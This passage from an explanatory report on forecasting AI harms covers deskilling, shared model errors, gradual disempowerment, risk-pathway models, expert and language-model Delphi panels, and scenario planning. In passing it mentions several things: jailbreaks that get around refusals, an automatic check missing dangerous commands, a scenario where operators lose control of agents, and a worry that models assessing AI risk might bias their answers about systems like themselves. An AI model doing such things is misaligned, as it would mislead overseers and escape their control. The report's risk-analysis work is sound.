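Human review also depends on reviewers being able to do the job themselves. The best-known evidence that this ability can fade comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel. AI can mark possible growths on the screen. In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations that Polish doctors performed without AI in the three months before and after their clinics introduced it. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after.

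*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) describes a Norwegian trial that followed doctors before they had AI, while they used it and after it was taken away. The trial found no significant loss of skill.

| | Poland | Norway |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Existing records, before and after AI arrived | Planned trial in three phases |
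| Doctors | 19 experienced | 6 experienced, 7 less experienced |
| Examinations without AI | 1,443 | 3,274 |
| What counted as a find | At least one adenoma | At least one polyp of 5 mm or more |
| Experienced doctors, before and after | 28.4%, 22.4% | 28.3%, 27.2% |
| Odds ratio (95% interval) | 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89) | 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12) |
| Less experienced doctors, before and after | Not studied | 31.9%, 36.3% |

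The two studies conflict less than their headlines suggest. An odds ratio of about 0.8, which would mean a modest loss of skill, lies within both studies' intervals, although they counted different finds. Sánchez notes that a change in the mix of patients or a seasonal effect could explain the Polish result. In Norway, AI hadn't improved the experienced doctors' detection rate even while they used it, so perhaps they never came to rely on it. Three of the seven less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. An editorial on a third study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls that study's results "a reassuring signal".

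A forecaster should therefore treat skill loss as a real possibility, at least over months, though its size is uncertain. None of this evidence covers people who learn a job with AI from the first day, since even the less experienced Norwegian doctors had already performed at least 100 examinations. A decline in unaided performance would be a warning sign. To check for it, the treasurer could compare the tariffs by hand once a quarter, and the committee could record how long it took and whether the answer was right.

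### Errors shared by many users of one model

If 10,000 halls each have an independent 1% chance of choosing a bad tariff in a given year, about 100 will do so, and the number will almost certainly fall between 70 and 130. If they all use the same model, and each year it has a 1% chance of a flaw that misleads every hall, the expected number is still 100. But all 10,000 halls will choose badly in one year out of 100 and none will in the other 99, so a good record over several years is weak evidence of safety.

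Older predictive systems show how long a shared flaw can go unnoticed. According to Sánchez, hundreds of American hospitals were using the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, before anyone had evaluated it independently. A later test on 38,455 hospital stays found that it missed two thirds of cases and that 88% of its alerts were false. Doctors saw one alert at a time, so they couldn't judge the overall pattern. Another commercial program chose patients for extra care by using past spending as a measure of illness. Hospitals spend less on Black patients than on others who are equally ill, so the program overlooked many of them. In a simulation, measuring illness directly raised the share of selected patients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%.

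Stein applies the same reasoning to agents. Many of them run on the same few models, so one faulty update could cause failures in many places at once. Some regulators already track how much critical organisations depend on a few models, and that concentration is the most direct indicator of this risk. Automatic checks can add to the risk. Anthropic's check let through 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the human testers had caught only 6 of those. The check was far better than the people it replaced, but a weakness in it would affect every customer who relies on it.

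### Failures passed between agents

When agents work together, one agent's output becomes another's input, so errors can spread. Suppose an energy supplier's agent quotes a hall too low a price. The hall's tariff agent accepts the quote, its accounting agent puts it in the budget, and its booking agent lowers the hire charges to match. Each of the hall's agents may have done its own task correctly, and a test of any one of them would find no fault. If each of the three has a 90% chance of passing on an error it receives, the misquote has a 73% chance (0.9³) of affecting the people who hire the hall.

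Agents can also cause trouble by reacting to the same event in the same way. Stein describes financial agents that all withdraw money at once and leave a bank short of cash, and agents that flood government websites or emergency phone lines meant for people. But Stein writes that structural risks from agents were "mostly theoretical" and had not yet materialised. Forecasters have little data here, so their estimates depend mainly on reasoning about how the harms could occur.

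They can at least measure how often agents depend on each other's work. Anthropic reports that on GitHub, the largest code-sharing site, the proportion of projects with signs of coding agents has more than doubled since late 2025. In Stein's data, 62% of new tool servers in February 2026 showed signs that an AI system had helped write them, up from 6% in January 2025. So agents increasingly use tools that other agents helped build. For finance, Stein proposes that regulators track agents' share of all transactions, whether agents' transactions cluster in particular markets or at particular times, and how closely agents' actions correlate.

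### Gradual disempowerment

The most far-reaching version of this concern is gradual disempowerment. Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue that institutions serve people partly because they need them. A government needs citizens who work and pay taxes, and a company needs staff. If AI systems come to do this work better and more cheaply, institutions lose one reason to look after people's interests. According to the summary in *Why do we need social singularity* (Jedlička, 2026), people would lose influence over the economy as AI replaced their labour, over culture as AI produced more of it, and over the state as AI took on more of its administration. Losses in one area would make losses in the others more likely. This could happen without any AI system seizing power, and each step could look sensible to the people taking it.

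*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of critical notes on the paper, accepts that wages may disappear but doubts that all of humanity would lose control. People would still own capital, which AI systems could invest for them, and governments could tax whatever AI systems earned. People would still choose their own films and news, and the leaders of states and AI companies could ask truthful AI advisers whether they were about to lose power. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* concludes that the convincing versions of the argument depend either on misaligned AI, meaning systems that don't pursue what people want, or on a few people gaining power over everyone else. It estimates that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as one of those two outcomes. It adds that handing decisions to well-aligned AI could be good, and that society can respond to gradual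 problems as they appear.

One reply is that ownership and taxation depend on a state that enforces them, and the argument casts doubt on the state's reasons for doing so. *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement*, an essay by one of the original paper's authors, responds to the hope that everyone could have a personal AI representative. It points out that companies and governments would have representatives too, and could pay for more powerful ones. A citizen who sues a large company is now up against other human minds, but in future the company could buy more thinking. The essay also objects that economic arguments take people's preferences as given, although a culture made largely by AI would help to shape them.

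Jedlička instead criticises the scenario for including only feedback that makes matters worse. Historically, people have organised, resisted and changed course when a technology threatened them, and their beliefs about AI may affect events as much as what AI does. Jedlička therefore considers a smooth decline unlikely and serious social conflict more likely.

The two sides disagree mainly about whether anyone would ultimately keep power. They largely agree that people who own little and depend on their work for income could lose much of their influence, and forecasters can study this possibility first. Possible indicators include the shares of national income and tax revenue that come from wages, and the number of public decisions that no official could explain without the AI system that made them.

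### Why these harms are harder to forecast than misuse

Someone forecasting misuse can usually name an event, such as a successful attack on a power grid by a given date, and count attempts and successes. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes gradual loss of control, by contrast, as involving many agents and having no single defining event. Small disruptions weaken a society until a shock it could once have absorbed becomes a catastrophe. An observer might blame that last shock and overlook the years of growing dependence.

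Harms that develop slowly are also harder to measure. The colonoscopy studies could measure skill loss because the doctors had worked without AI first. Once everyone uses a tool, there is no such baseline, and METR has already found that many programmers won't join a trial that requires them to work without AI. Society can respond to problems as they emerge only if somebody has taken measurements early enough to notice them, and if enough people can still do the work when the systems have to be switched off.

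Behaviour also changes with the technology, which can make an indicator lose its meaning. By June 2026, 25% of Claude Code sessions began with permission checks switched off, which was some evidence of users' trust. In August Anthropic made its automatic check the default on most plans. If fewer people approve actions by hand after that, the change may reflect the new setting rather than users' trust, and a forecaster who had extended the earlier trend would have been measuring two different things.

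Forecasters can predict the indicators themselves, for example by asking whether treasurers who have used the agent for a year will catch fewer than 10% of planted errors in December 2027. The supplier can begin collecting the data now, while some treasurers still do their own accounts.

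## Estimating the probability of harm

Suppose a forecaster expects AI systems to write convincing fake invoices by next year. To turn this capability forecast into an estimate of how much money people will lose, the forecaster describes the chain of steps from a system and an actor to a harm, called a risk pathway, and estimates a number for each part.

### The arithmetic of a risk pathway

In an invented example, criminals email 200 fake invoices a year to the village halls of one county. An attempt succeeds only if the email gets past the spam filter, the treasurer believes it and the bank lets the payment through. The expected number of successes is the number of attempts multiplied by the probability of passing each stage. Multiplying that by the damage from each success, here £5,000, gives the expected loss.

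| | Attempts | Passes filter | Treasurer believes it | Bank lets it through | Successes a year | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 200 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 2 | £10,000 |
| AI makes the invoices twice as convincing | 200 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 4 | £20,000 |
| AI also allows half as many attempts again | 300 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 6 | £30,000 |

Each probability applies only to attempts that have passed the earlier stages. The 0.2, for instance, means that 20% of the treasurers who receive the invoice believe it. An uplift study could supply the 0.4 in the second row.

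A stage that AI doesn't help with limits the number of successful attempts. If AI got every email past the filter and convinced every treasurer, 300 attempts a year would still produce only 30 successes if the bank stopped nine payments in ten. If the bank stopped 999 in 1,000, they would produce about one success every three years. Criminals could then increase their successes only by making more attempts or finding a way past the bank. Forecasters therefore look for the hardest stage, the bottleneck, and ask whether AI helps with it. Help at that stage can also increase successes the most, because AI can at most double a probability of 0.5 but could raise one of 0.1 tenfold.

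Uncertainty about one stage makes the final estimate uncertain by the same factor. If the forecaster knows only that the bank lets through between 2% and 30% of these payments, the 6 successes in the last row become anything from 1.2 to 18. When several numbers are uncertain, the uncertainty in their product depends on whether the errors have a common cause. Suppose three of the numbers could each be wrong by a factor of 3 in either direction. If the errors are independent, some of them cancel, and the equivalent range for the product is a factor of about 7 (3^√3). If all three are wrong by a factor of 3 in the same direction, the product is wrong by a factor of 27.

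Most current models of AI risk treat their parameters as independent. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, says this is rarely justified, because an AI system that is good at one step of an attack is likely to be good at others. Accounting for these links quickly becomes laborious, since five parameters form 10 pairs and ten form 45.

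### The Delphi method

Police records or experiments can supply some of the numbers, but many others have never been measured. For those, forecasters use expert elicitation, a structured way of collecting and combining experts' probability estimates. Its standard form is the Delphi method, which the American research organisation RAND developed in the 1950s. Every expert receives the same briefing and independently writes an estimate with reasons. A facilitator removes the names and circulates a summary of the estimates and arguments, including the reasons for unusual answers. The experts revise their estimates, and the process repeats for a set number of rounds or until the answers settle. Anonymity makes people less likely to defer to a senior colleague.

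Suppose five fraud specialists estimate how often a bank would let a fake invoice through. Four answer 5%. The fifth answers 40%, explaining that many customers have just moved to accounts with instant payments, which skip the usual check. The others didn't know this, and in the next round they raise their estimates to 25%. Averaging the original answers would have given 12% without showing that instant payments skip the check.

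The method is slow. According to *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026), a three-round study typically takes three to four months. A 1990 assessment of five American nuclear plants took several hundred experts several years.

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) compared 24 kinds of AI risk in a Delphi study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They recruited 272 specialists, of whom 214 completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. For each risk they knew about, participants divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. Assuming no new safeguards, participants gave catastrophe an average probability of at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. Assuming cost-effective safeguards,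 the average stayed above 10% for five risks, including dangerous AI capabilities, for which it fell from 21.5% to 12%.

There are good reasons to discount these high figures. People who worry about AI may be more likely to join such a study, and participants rated the risks in their own specialities. The definition also combines outcomes of very different severity, since a loss of $100 billion is a much lower threshold than a million deaths. The figures are also means, which a few very high answers can dominate. If nine people answer 1% and a tenth answers 90%, the mean is 9.9%, while the median, or middle answer, is 1%. Saeri and colleagues describe the figures as summaries of belief, not calibrated frequencies.

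### SaferAI's models of cyber risk

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) from SaferAI and its partners combined expert estimates with explicit attack pathways to build nine models of cyberattacks. The attacks range from phishing by amateurs (fake messages that trick people into giving away money or access) to espionage by states. Each model multiplies four factors: the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes per year, the probability that an attempt passes every step, and the damage from a successful attack. The steps come from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' methods into 14 tactics. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) at Anthropic have since used the same catalogue to classify observed misuse of AI, which may make it easier to compare the models with real attacks.

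The team first estimated each factor for attackers who get no real benefit from AI, using case studies and figures from police, government agencies and security companies. It then linked the factors to two benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench. BountyBench uses 40 real software flaws that companies had paid people to find. The team told experts the hardest benchmark task that a hypothetical AI system could solve, and asked them to estimate each factor for attackers who had that system. Repeating this for five tasks of increasing difficulty produced a curve from benchmark score to risk. A forecaster who predicts next year's score can use the curve to estimate next year's risk.

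Human experts made these estimates for only one of the nine models, the one covering ransomware attacks on small businesses. Ransomware is software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. Each had to give 50 estimates, with a lowest and highest plausible value for each, and then revise them after an online discussion. Some of the experts appeared to make mistakes. One gave a figure that was a third of the estimate without AI, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability. For the other eight models, the team simulated experts by instructing Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five different cybersecurity specialists.

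A Monte Carlo simulation combined the estimates by repeating a calculation many times with randomly drawn inputs. In each run, it picked one expert, drew a value for every factor from that expert's ranges and multiplied the values. Drawing all the values from the same expert preserved some of the links between them, since an expert who is pessimistic about one factor may be pessimistic about the rest. The results of all the runs formed a distribution of expected annual losses.

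In seven of the nine risk models, the best AI available in October 2025 increased the expected loss, most for amateur phishing. The estimated loss was higher still for an AI system that could solve every benchmark task. None of the four factors explained most of the increase across the models, but the number of attempts per attacker was never the main cause. AI systems have improved a great deal since then, so the October 2025 estimates are out of date.

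Two of the models showed AI reducing the risk, from state espionage and from ransomware attacks on large companies. The simulated experts argued that AI tools of the time would slow skilled attackers down or mislead them, but the way they expressed uncertainty also contributed. For quantities such as damage, the team calculated the average from a lowest value a, a most likely value m and a highest value b:

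average = (a + 4m + b) / 6

Suppose the range without AI is 5 to 100, with a most likely value of 10. The average is (5 + 40 + 100)/6, or about 24. If a simulated expert keeps the minimum and the most likely value the same but gives a maximum of 15, the average falls to 10. The estimated risk has more than halved, although the expert has given no reason to think that attacks will usually do less damage.

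A small chance of very large losses can account for most of an expected loss. In the ransomware model, the human experts' average was higher than at least three quarters of the simulated results. A company deciding how much insurance to buy would learn more from the probability of losing over $10 million than from this average. Human experts also estimated much larger increases from AI than simulated experts did, sometimes more than ten times as large.

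Murray and colleagues suggest using their estimates to compare risks and advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers. Their risk models leave out how defenders would respond to AI-assisted attacks, which probably makes the estimates too high. The team also assumed that attackers can get past an AI company's safeguards. Adding a factor for the probability of getting access would correct this, but the team left it out because determined attackers could still get past the safeguards on leading AI models.

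### A forecast of biological risk

Researchers can also ask people to estimate the final probability directly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a 2025 study of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters. Participants estimated the probability that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They then estimated it again under 13 hypothetical advances in AI and with various safeguards. The table gives the median expert's answers.

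| Condition | Probability in 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best of several teams of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make an influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |

Participants could allow for whatever AI progress they expected by 2028, so the 0.3% is not an estimate of the risk without AI. A constant annual risk of 0.3% amounts to about 3% over ten years, and an annual risk of 1.5% amounts to about 14%. The generalist forecasters gave similar answers.

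One safeguard was for AI companies to keep their leading models' weights private and prevent jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's refusals. The other was a law requiring companies that sell synthetic genetic material to check their customers and orders. Together they removed about nine tenths of the forecast increase in risk from AI. This makes sense because checks on orders can stop an attempt at a stage of the risk pathway where an AI system's advice is of limited use. But the forecast doesn't apply where an open-weight model of similar ability is available.

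Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030. The institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found that OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025, within months of the survey. Taken literally, the experts' answers implied that the estimate should rise from 0.3% to 1.5%.

This increase did not appear in a later survey, described in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* by Parry, Williams and colleagues. After o3's result was public, the institute asked 77 forecasters about a similar event, and their median was again 0.3%. The participants and the exact question differed, so the comparison is loose. One possible explanation is that people who imagined AI matching top virologists on a test pictured a system much more useful in a laboratory than o3 turned out to be. If so, forecasts that depend on a benchmark result may partly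 reflect broader abilities that people assume will come with it.

The median forecast was 0.3%, but a quarter of the forecasters gave 0.005% or less and a quarter gave 1% or more, a 200-fold difference. The same forecasters had also been asked to predict the results of the laboratory trial in which AI gave novices no significant advantage. In that trial, 5.2% of the novices with AI completed the core tasks. Superforecasters came closest, expecting 16%, while the virologists expected 40%. The groups were too small to establish that superforecasters are generally better at predicting such results. Sixty-five people answered again after learning the result. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of epidemic risk, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it, and the median fell to 0.2%.

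The forecasters also considered a future trial in which AI made novices five times as likely to succeed. Their median estimate of the annual risk then only about doubled, from 0.3% to 0.7%. Part of the risk doesn't depend on novices, since the definition includes laboratory accidents. A novice who can do the laboratory work would also have to complete other stages that the trial did not test.

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report from the research organisation GovAI, instead used an explicit model based on past cases and expert estimates. It estimated that a large hypothetical increase in the abilities of science graduates would raise the annual probability of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker from 0.15% to 1.0%. The report equates this increase with 12,000 extra expected deaths a year, which implies about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic (12,000/0.0085). A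 reader who thinks such an epidemic would typically kill a tenth as many people can divide the expected deaths by ten and keep the rest of the model.

Both studies estimated that advanced AI would make an epidemic roughly five to seven times as likely, and outside reviewers of the GovAI report gave similar median estimates. This agreement is some evidence that the result doesn't depend on one particular way of asking the question. But both studies rely heavily on expert judgement in a field with very few past cases, so the experts could all be wrong in the same way.

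### Replacing the panel with language models

Scalable Delphi uses language models for every role. Five copies of one model each play a specialist, such as a malware analyst or a former intelligence officer, and another is the facilitator. Lorenz and Fritz wanted a panel that could produce hundreds of estimates quickly and repeat them whenever the evidence changed. Fritz also co-authored SaferAI's cyber study, so Scalable Delphi is not a fully independent check of simulated experts.

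Nobody knows the true probability that a particular attack will succeed, so Lorenz and Fritz tested the method on questions with known answers. They hid one AI agent's score on a cybersecurity benchmark and asked the panel to estimate it from the other agents' scores. On three benchmarks, panels of GPT-5.1 or Claude Opus 4.1 were wrong by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average. Guessing the mean of the other agents' scores gave errors of 12 to 20 points. The correlation between estimated and actual scores was between 0.91 and 0.98, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

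The panel also did worse with less information, as a reliable panel should. When Lorenz and Fritz withheld the names of the agents and the benchmark, the correlation on Cybench dropped from 0.97 to −0.22. However, most of the improvement from the extra information came from identifying the agent, and a description of the benchmark barely helped. The test therefore mainly shows that language models can identify which AI agents are strong. Estimating how often criminals succeed against real companies requires different knowledge, which this test doesn't cover. The panellists' stated ranges were also too narrow to rely on, containing the true score in only 39% to 80% of cases.

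Lorenz and Fritz then repeated three earlier studies, using language models in place of human experts. In a SaferAI study of malware, GPT-5.1's estimates differed from those of one human panel by 5.0 points on average and Opus 4.1's by 12.8, while the two human panels differed from each other by 16.6. On the ransomware model, the language models came close to people's estimates of probabilities, but often not of quantities such as the number of attackers. The last study, on sea-level rise, tested the method outside computing. Both language models estimated that, under high warming, melting ice sheets would add about half as much to sea level by 2050 as the human median.

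A simulated panel can also be rerun far faster than a human panel can be reconvened, which helped correct an ambiguous question in the ransomware comparison. Both models estimated ransom payments below the figure without AI. The briefing said that 30% of victims pay a ransom and that the payment is $550,000. The question was about the $550,000, but in each panel four of the five simulated experts had started from the product of the two figures, $165,000. Lorenz and Fritz found this by reading the models' reasoning. They reworded the question, and GPT-5.1's new estimates were within 6% of the human median.

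The main danger is that every member of such a panel makes the same error. On the ransomware questions, estimates from different specialists played by the same model differed by only 2.4 points at first and 0.5 after seeing the facilitator's summary, while estimates from the same specialist played by different models differed by 4.8 points and then 4.4. Five specialists played by one model are therefore closer to a single opinion than to five. If the model overestimates a probability by 20 points, all five probably will, and their close agreement will make the estimate look more certain than it is. Lorenz and Fritz recommend judging uncertainty from the first round and from disagreements between models.

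Forecasters can't simply correct for the bias in AI models' estimates, because its direction varies. SaferAI's simulated experts estimated much smaller increases in risk than people did, while Opus 4.1 predicted that AI would cause a larger increase in the number of attackers than people predicted. Jackson and colleagues add that using AI systems to estimate the risks of AI is somewhat circular. More capable models might recognise that they are assessing systems like themselves and give biased answers. There is no evidence that this has affected the results so far, but the possibility is a reason to have people make the most important estimates and to use several models for the rest.

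### Probabilistic risk assessment

SaferAI and the Forecasting Research Institute started from harms that people were already worried about, whereas probabilistic risk assessment starts from the system and searches for all the ways it could cause harm. Its first large-scale use was an American study of nuclear reactors published in 1975. Engineers drew fault trees, which work backwards from an accident to the combinations of failures that could cause it, and event trees, which work forwards from an initial fault to its possible outcomes. They could then put probabilities on the branches, often using the known failure rates of pumps, valves and other parts.

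An AI model has no parts with known failure rates, and it may fail in ways that nobody has seen before. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) therefore organises the search for possible harms around the system's capabilities, its knowledge, its tools and access, and the areas of life it could affect. Assessors go through these one by one, tracing pathways forwards to possible harms and backwards from harms to their causes. For the village hall, they might work forwards from the agent's access to payments and find that it could pay a bill twice. They might also work backwards from the loss of all the hall's savings and realise that the agent can change the treasurer's contact details, so that the bank's fraud warning would never reach the treasurer.

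Assessors then place each pathway in a band of likelihood and a band of severity, each typically spanning a factor of ten. If an error has between a 1 in 1,000 and a 1 in 100 chance of happening each year, and would cost £10,000 to £100,000, the expected loss is between £10 and £1,000 a year. A report card combines the results for all the pathways, and assessors record the evidence and assumptions behind each one.

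The wide bands suit a subject with so little data, and the systematic search makes assessors less likely to overlook a risk. But the bands are too coarse to show whether a safeguard has cut a risk by a third. Assessors could at least try to estimate such a change with SaferAI's models. Jackson and colleagues warn that adding up a few chosen scenarios may give only a lower bound on total risk. Probabilistic risk assessment reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because assessors can't be sure their list is complete.

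### Are the numbers falsely precise?

An estimate of 0.3% looks like a measurement, even when it is the median of guesses that differ by a factor of 200. Insurers can check a model of flood risk against flood records, but nobody can check estimates of AI catastrophes this way because those catastrophes haven't happened. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe doubted that more detailed models were worth building with such poor data, because the detail may only give a false sense of accuracy. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that the limits of expert elicitation for advanced AI haven't been studied enough.

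Murray and colleagues reply that publishing specific numbers lets experts see where they disagree. Two people may both call the risk of invoice fraud "moderate", although one thinks the bank lets through 2% of fake payments and the other thinks 30%. Writing these figures down would show them that they agree about everything else and could settle the matter by checking the bank's records. Leaving the numbers out would make the disagreement harder to find without making their judgements more accurate.

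How much the uncertainty matters depends on the decision. Suppose training for treasurers would reduce the share who believe a fake invoice from 0.4 to 0.1. It would prevent three quarters of the losses whatever share of the payments the bank lets through, so the committee can compare it with other kinds of training without knowing that share. But if the training costs £20,000 a year, the committee needs to know the share to decide whether the training is worth buying. With 300 attempts, it would save £4,500 a year if the bank lets through 2% of the payments and £67,500 if it lets through 30%. Rough estimates are therefore often good enough for ranking safeguards but much less reliable for judging whether a risk is acceptable. Jackson and colleagues similarly accept rough or low estimates for setting priorities, but suggest cautious upper estimates for enforcing a limit on risk.

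SaferAI's method starts from the present number of attackers and attempts and then estimates how AI would change them. This doesn't work for a kind of attack that nobody has yet attempted, because both numbers are zero, and multiplying zero by any increase still gives zero. The forecaster has to invent a starting figure, and the answer then depends mostly on that figure. The same problem arises for the risk of people losing control of an AI system on a catastrophic scale, because there are no past cases from which to estimate how often it would happen.

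## Writing scenarios when probabilities cannot be estimated

Forecasters with no past cases to count can still write several scenarios and check whether a policy would work in each. Suppose a supplier offers the village hall a five-year contract for its tariff agent. The committee doesn't know how likely it is that agents will become far cheaper, or that energy companies will stop dealing with people. But if the contract would work badly in both cases, the committee should ask for a break clause.

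*Dark Speculation* (2025) argues that for the most advanced AI nobody can even list all the relevant events, so there is nothing definite to attach probabilities to. It therefore proposes constructing scenarios of possible harms systematically. The UK government's 2023 paper *Future risks of frontier AI* objects to relying on numbers alone for a more practical reason, which is that quantitative forecasts may leave out what people could achieve by combining AI systems, as well as the effects of regulation and public acceptance. The experts consulted for the paper gave dates for human-level general AI ranging from 2025 to 2070, and some said never, so an average of their answers would mean very little.

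### From 32 combinations to five stories

The Government Office for Science (GO-Science) advises British ministers and officials. It developed its first AI scenarios in 2023, and the government published them in April 2025. GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024) describes a four-step method that drew on more than 70 experts.

1. Identify the critical uncertainties, which are factors that matter a great deal and could turn out very differently. The team listed 27 and grouped them into five: capability, access, safety, level of use and international cooperation.
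2. Give each one two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030. At the low end of capability, AI systems only respond to requests under human oversight. At the high end, they set their own goals and improve themselves.
3. Combine the extremes, which gives 2⁵, or 32, possible futures. Remove the incoherent ones, which left 13, and ask experts to vote for the five most diverse and interesting.
4. Write each one up as a narrative, restoring the detail that the extremes left out.

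The consistency check in the third step compares outcomes two at a time. Five uncertainties form ten pairs, and each pair has four combinations of extremes, so there are 40 combinations to check. Rejecting one removes 8 of the 32 futures, because the other three uncertainties can still take either extreme. For example, a team might find it implausible that people would widely use very unsafe AI. Ruling that out would remove a quarter of the futures, yet GO-Science's later set includes a scenario in which it happens.

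GO-Science calls its own two-ended choices "unrealistically binary". It also left out any new action by the British government so that officials could test their own ideas. It included no largely benign future either, so the five scenarios were not a representative sample of what might happen.

### The 2026 revision

GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030*, published in June 2026, updated the set of scenarios and added labour displacement as a sixth uncertainty, because how widely firms use AI is a separate question from whether AI replaces their staff. The five new scenarios follow three trajectories for AI capability by 2030: AI outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks, matches most people at most cognitive tasks, or outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The scores in the table run from 1 (low) to 5 (high).

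| Scenario | Capability | Adoption | Security | What agents do | What people do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 1 | 4 | Routine digital work, often with limited access | Manage several agents and check on them periodically |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 3 | 2 | Similar work, often with significant access | The same, but operators occasionally lose control |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 4 | 5 | Month-long tasks within set limits | Review outputs, handle relationships and set strategy |
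| Transformation Economy | 3 | 5 | 4 | Entire projects from start to finish | Approve strategic decisions, and override AI less and less |
| Take-Off | 5 | 4 | 1 | Control critical systems and coordinate with other agents | Approve recommendations they struggle to understand |

The scenarios Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy have almost identical AI agents, which can do most of what a remote worker does, including jobs that would take an experienced person a month or longer. In Augmented Growth, law, custom and a shortage of computing power keep people "in the loop", with real oversight of most tasks. Most firms use AI to produce more, and unemployment stays stable. In Transformation Economy, most firms automate many remote jobs from 2029, and only half of the people replaced find new work. Forecasters who looked only at capability could not tell these two futures apart. Even in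 Augmented Growth, many workers can no longer do their jobs when the AI fails.

GO-Science also finds that capability could keep rising even if progress in AI models slows sharply, because people would find new ways to integrate existing systems and turn them into products. In the Slow Burn scenario, developers do this after a market correction in 2028. The finding rests on expert judgement, but it fits the CORE-Bench result, where changing the scaffold nearly doubled the same model's score. A slowdown in new models would therefore not keep the risk at its current level.

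GO-Science points to the rapid growth in METR's time horizons since its first set of scenarios. The low extreme in that set, a system that only responds to requests, no longer describes even current AI. In the new set, even the lowest capability score means systems substantially more capable than those of 2026. "AI Disappoints" became Slow Burn because GO-Science now thinks AI is unlikely to disappoint conclusively. Augmented Growth is new and provides a better balance of risks and opportunities. Transformation Economy has an adoption score of 5, up from 3 in its predecessor, because AI can't displace workers on the scale it describes unless many firms adopt it. The scores are rough, though. For example, Slow Burn's access score is 3 in the narrative but 2 in the list of changes.

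### One approval rule in two futures

GO-Science advises officials to stress-test a policy by asking what would help or hinder it in each scenario, who would gain or lose, and what they would need to adapt. For example, a policy might require a person to approve every high-stakes action by an AI agent. At a hypothetical insurance company, AI agents settle large claims and sign contracts, and a careful check of one action takes ten minutes.

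| | Augmented Growth | Transformation Economy |
|---|---|---|
| High-stakes actions a day | 200 | 4,000 |
| Reviewers, each working 8 hours | 5 | 2 |
| Time available for each action | 12 minutes | 14 seconds |

In Augmented Growth the rule mostly holds. The reviewers have enough time, and competitors keep people involved too, so the company loses little by complying. But workers' skills also fade in this scenario, and in Anthropic's test of human approval most people let a dangerous command through. Twelve minutes is enough for a proper check only if the reviewer uses the time and still understands insurance.

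In the Transformation Economy scenario, the company can obey the rule while its approvals become meaningless. Proper checks would need more than 80 reviewers, which would cancel much of the saving from automation. Competitors that ignored the rule could charge less, and competition in this scenario pushes firms to accept legal risks. Entry-level recruitment has collapsed in many sectors, so fewer people are learning to judge a claim. An agent that runs a whole project might also cause a large loss through many small actions, none of which counts as high-stakes.

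Requiring human approval only for irreversible actions, as the village hall's treasurer could, might work in both futures. Two reviewers can properly check 96 actions a day, or about 2% of the 4,000, and automatic delays and spending limits could cover the rest. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) similarly recommends approval tiers based on risk, independent review and audit logs for high-consequence uses. A regulator could also track the average time per approval. A fall from minutes to seconds would be an early sign of a move towards Transformation Economy.

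*Scenarios for the future of agentic AI*, by Britain's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, sets out four scenarios that combine high or low capability with high or low adoption. In "Just good enough to be everywhere", people use unreliable agents for nearly everything. The original rule fails here for another reason. Human approval is most valuable in this scenario because errors are frequent, but supervision is expensive and careless users may skip it.

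### Asking language models for ideas

Before writing scenarios, a team has to list what could go wrong, and people tend to think of what they already know. In *Agent-Supported Foresight for AI Systemic Risks*, Fröhling, Giaconia and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models could extend the list. They used the Futures Wheel, an exercise in which participants start with a new development, ask what would happen next, and then ask the same question about each answer. The third round was for systemic consequences, which affect whole markets or societies.

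Six copies of GPT-4.1 mini, assigned attitudes to AI ranging from alarmed to enthusiastic, separately listed possible consequences of a companion chatbot, a talking toy, a "griefbot" that imitates a dead relative, and an imaginary app for arranging assisted death. The researchers ran the exercise 30 times for each product. On average, a run produced 86 to 110 consequences, depending on the product, and 27 to 47 distinct risks remained after the models removed benefits and duplicates. For comparison, 42 experts and 42 members of the public did the exercise, and 36 of these 84 people could ask an AI system for help.

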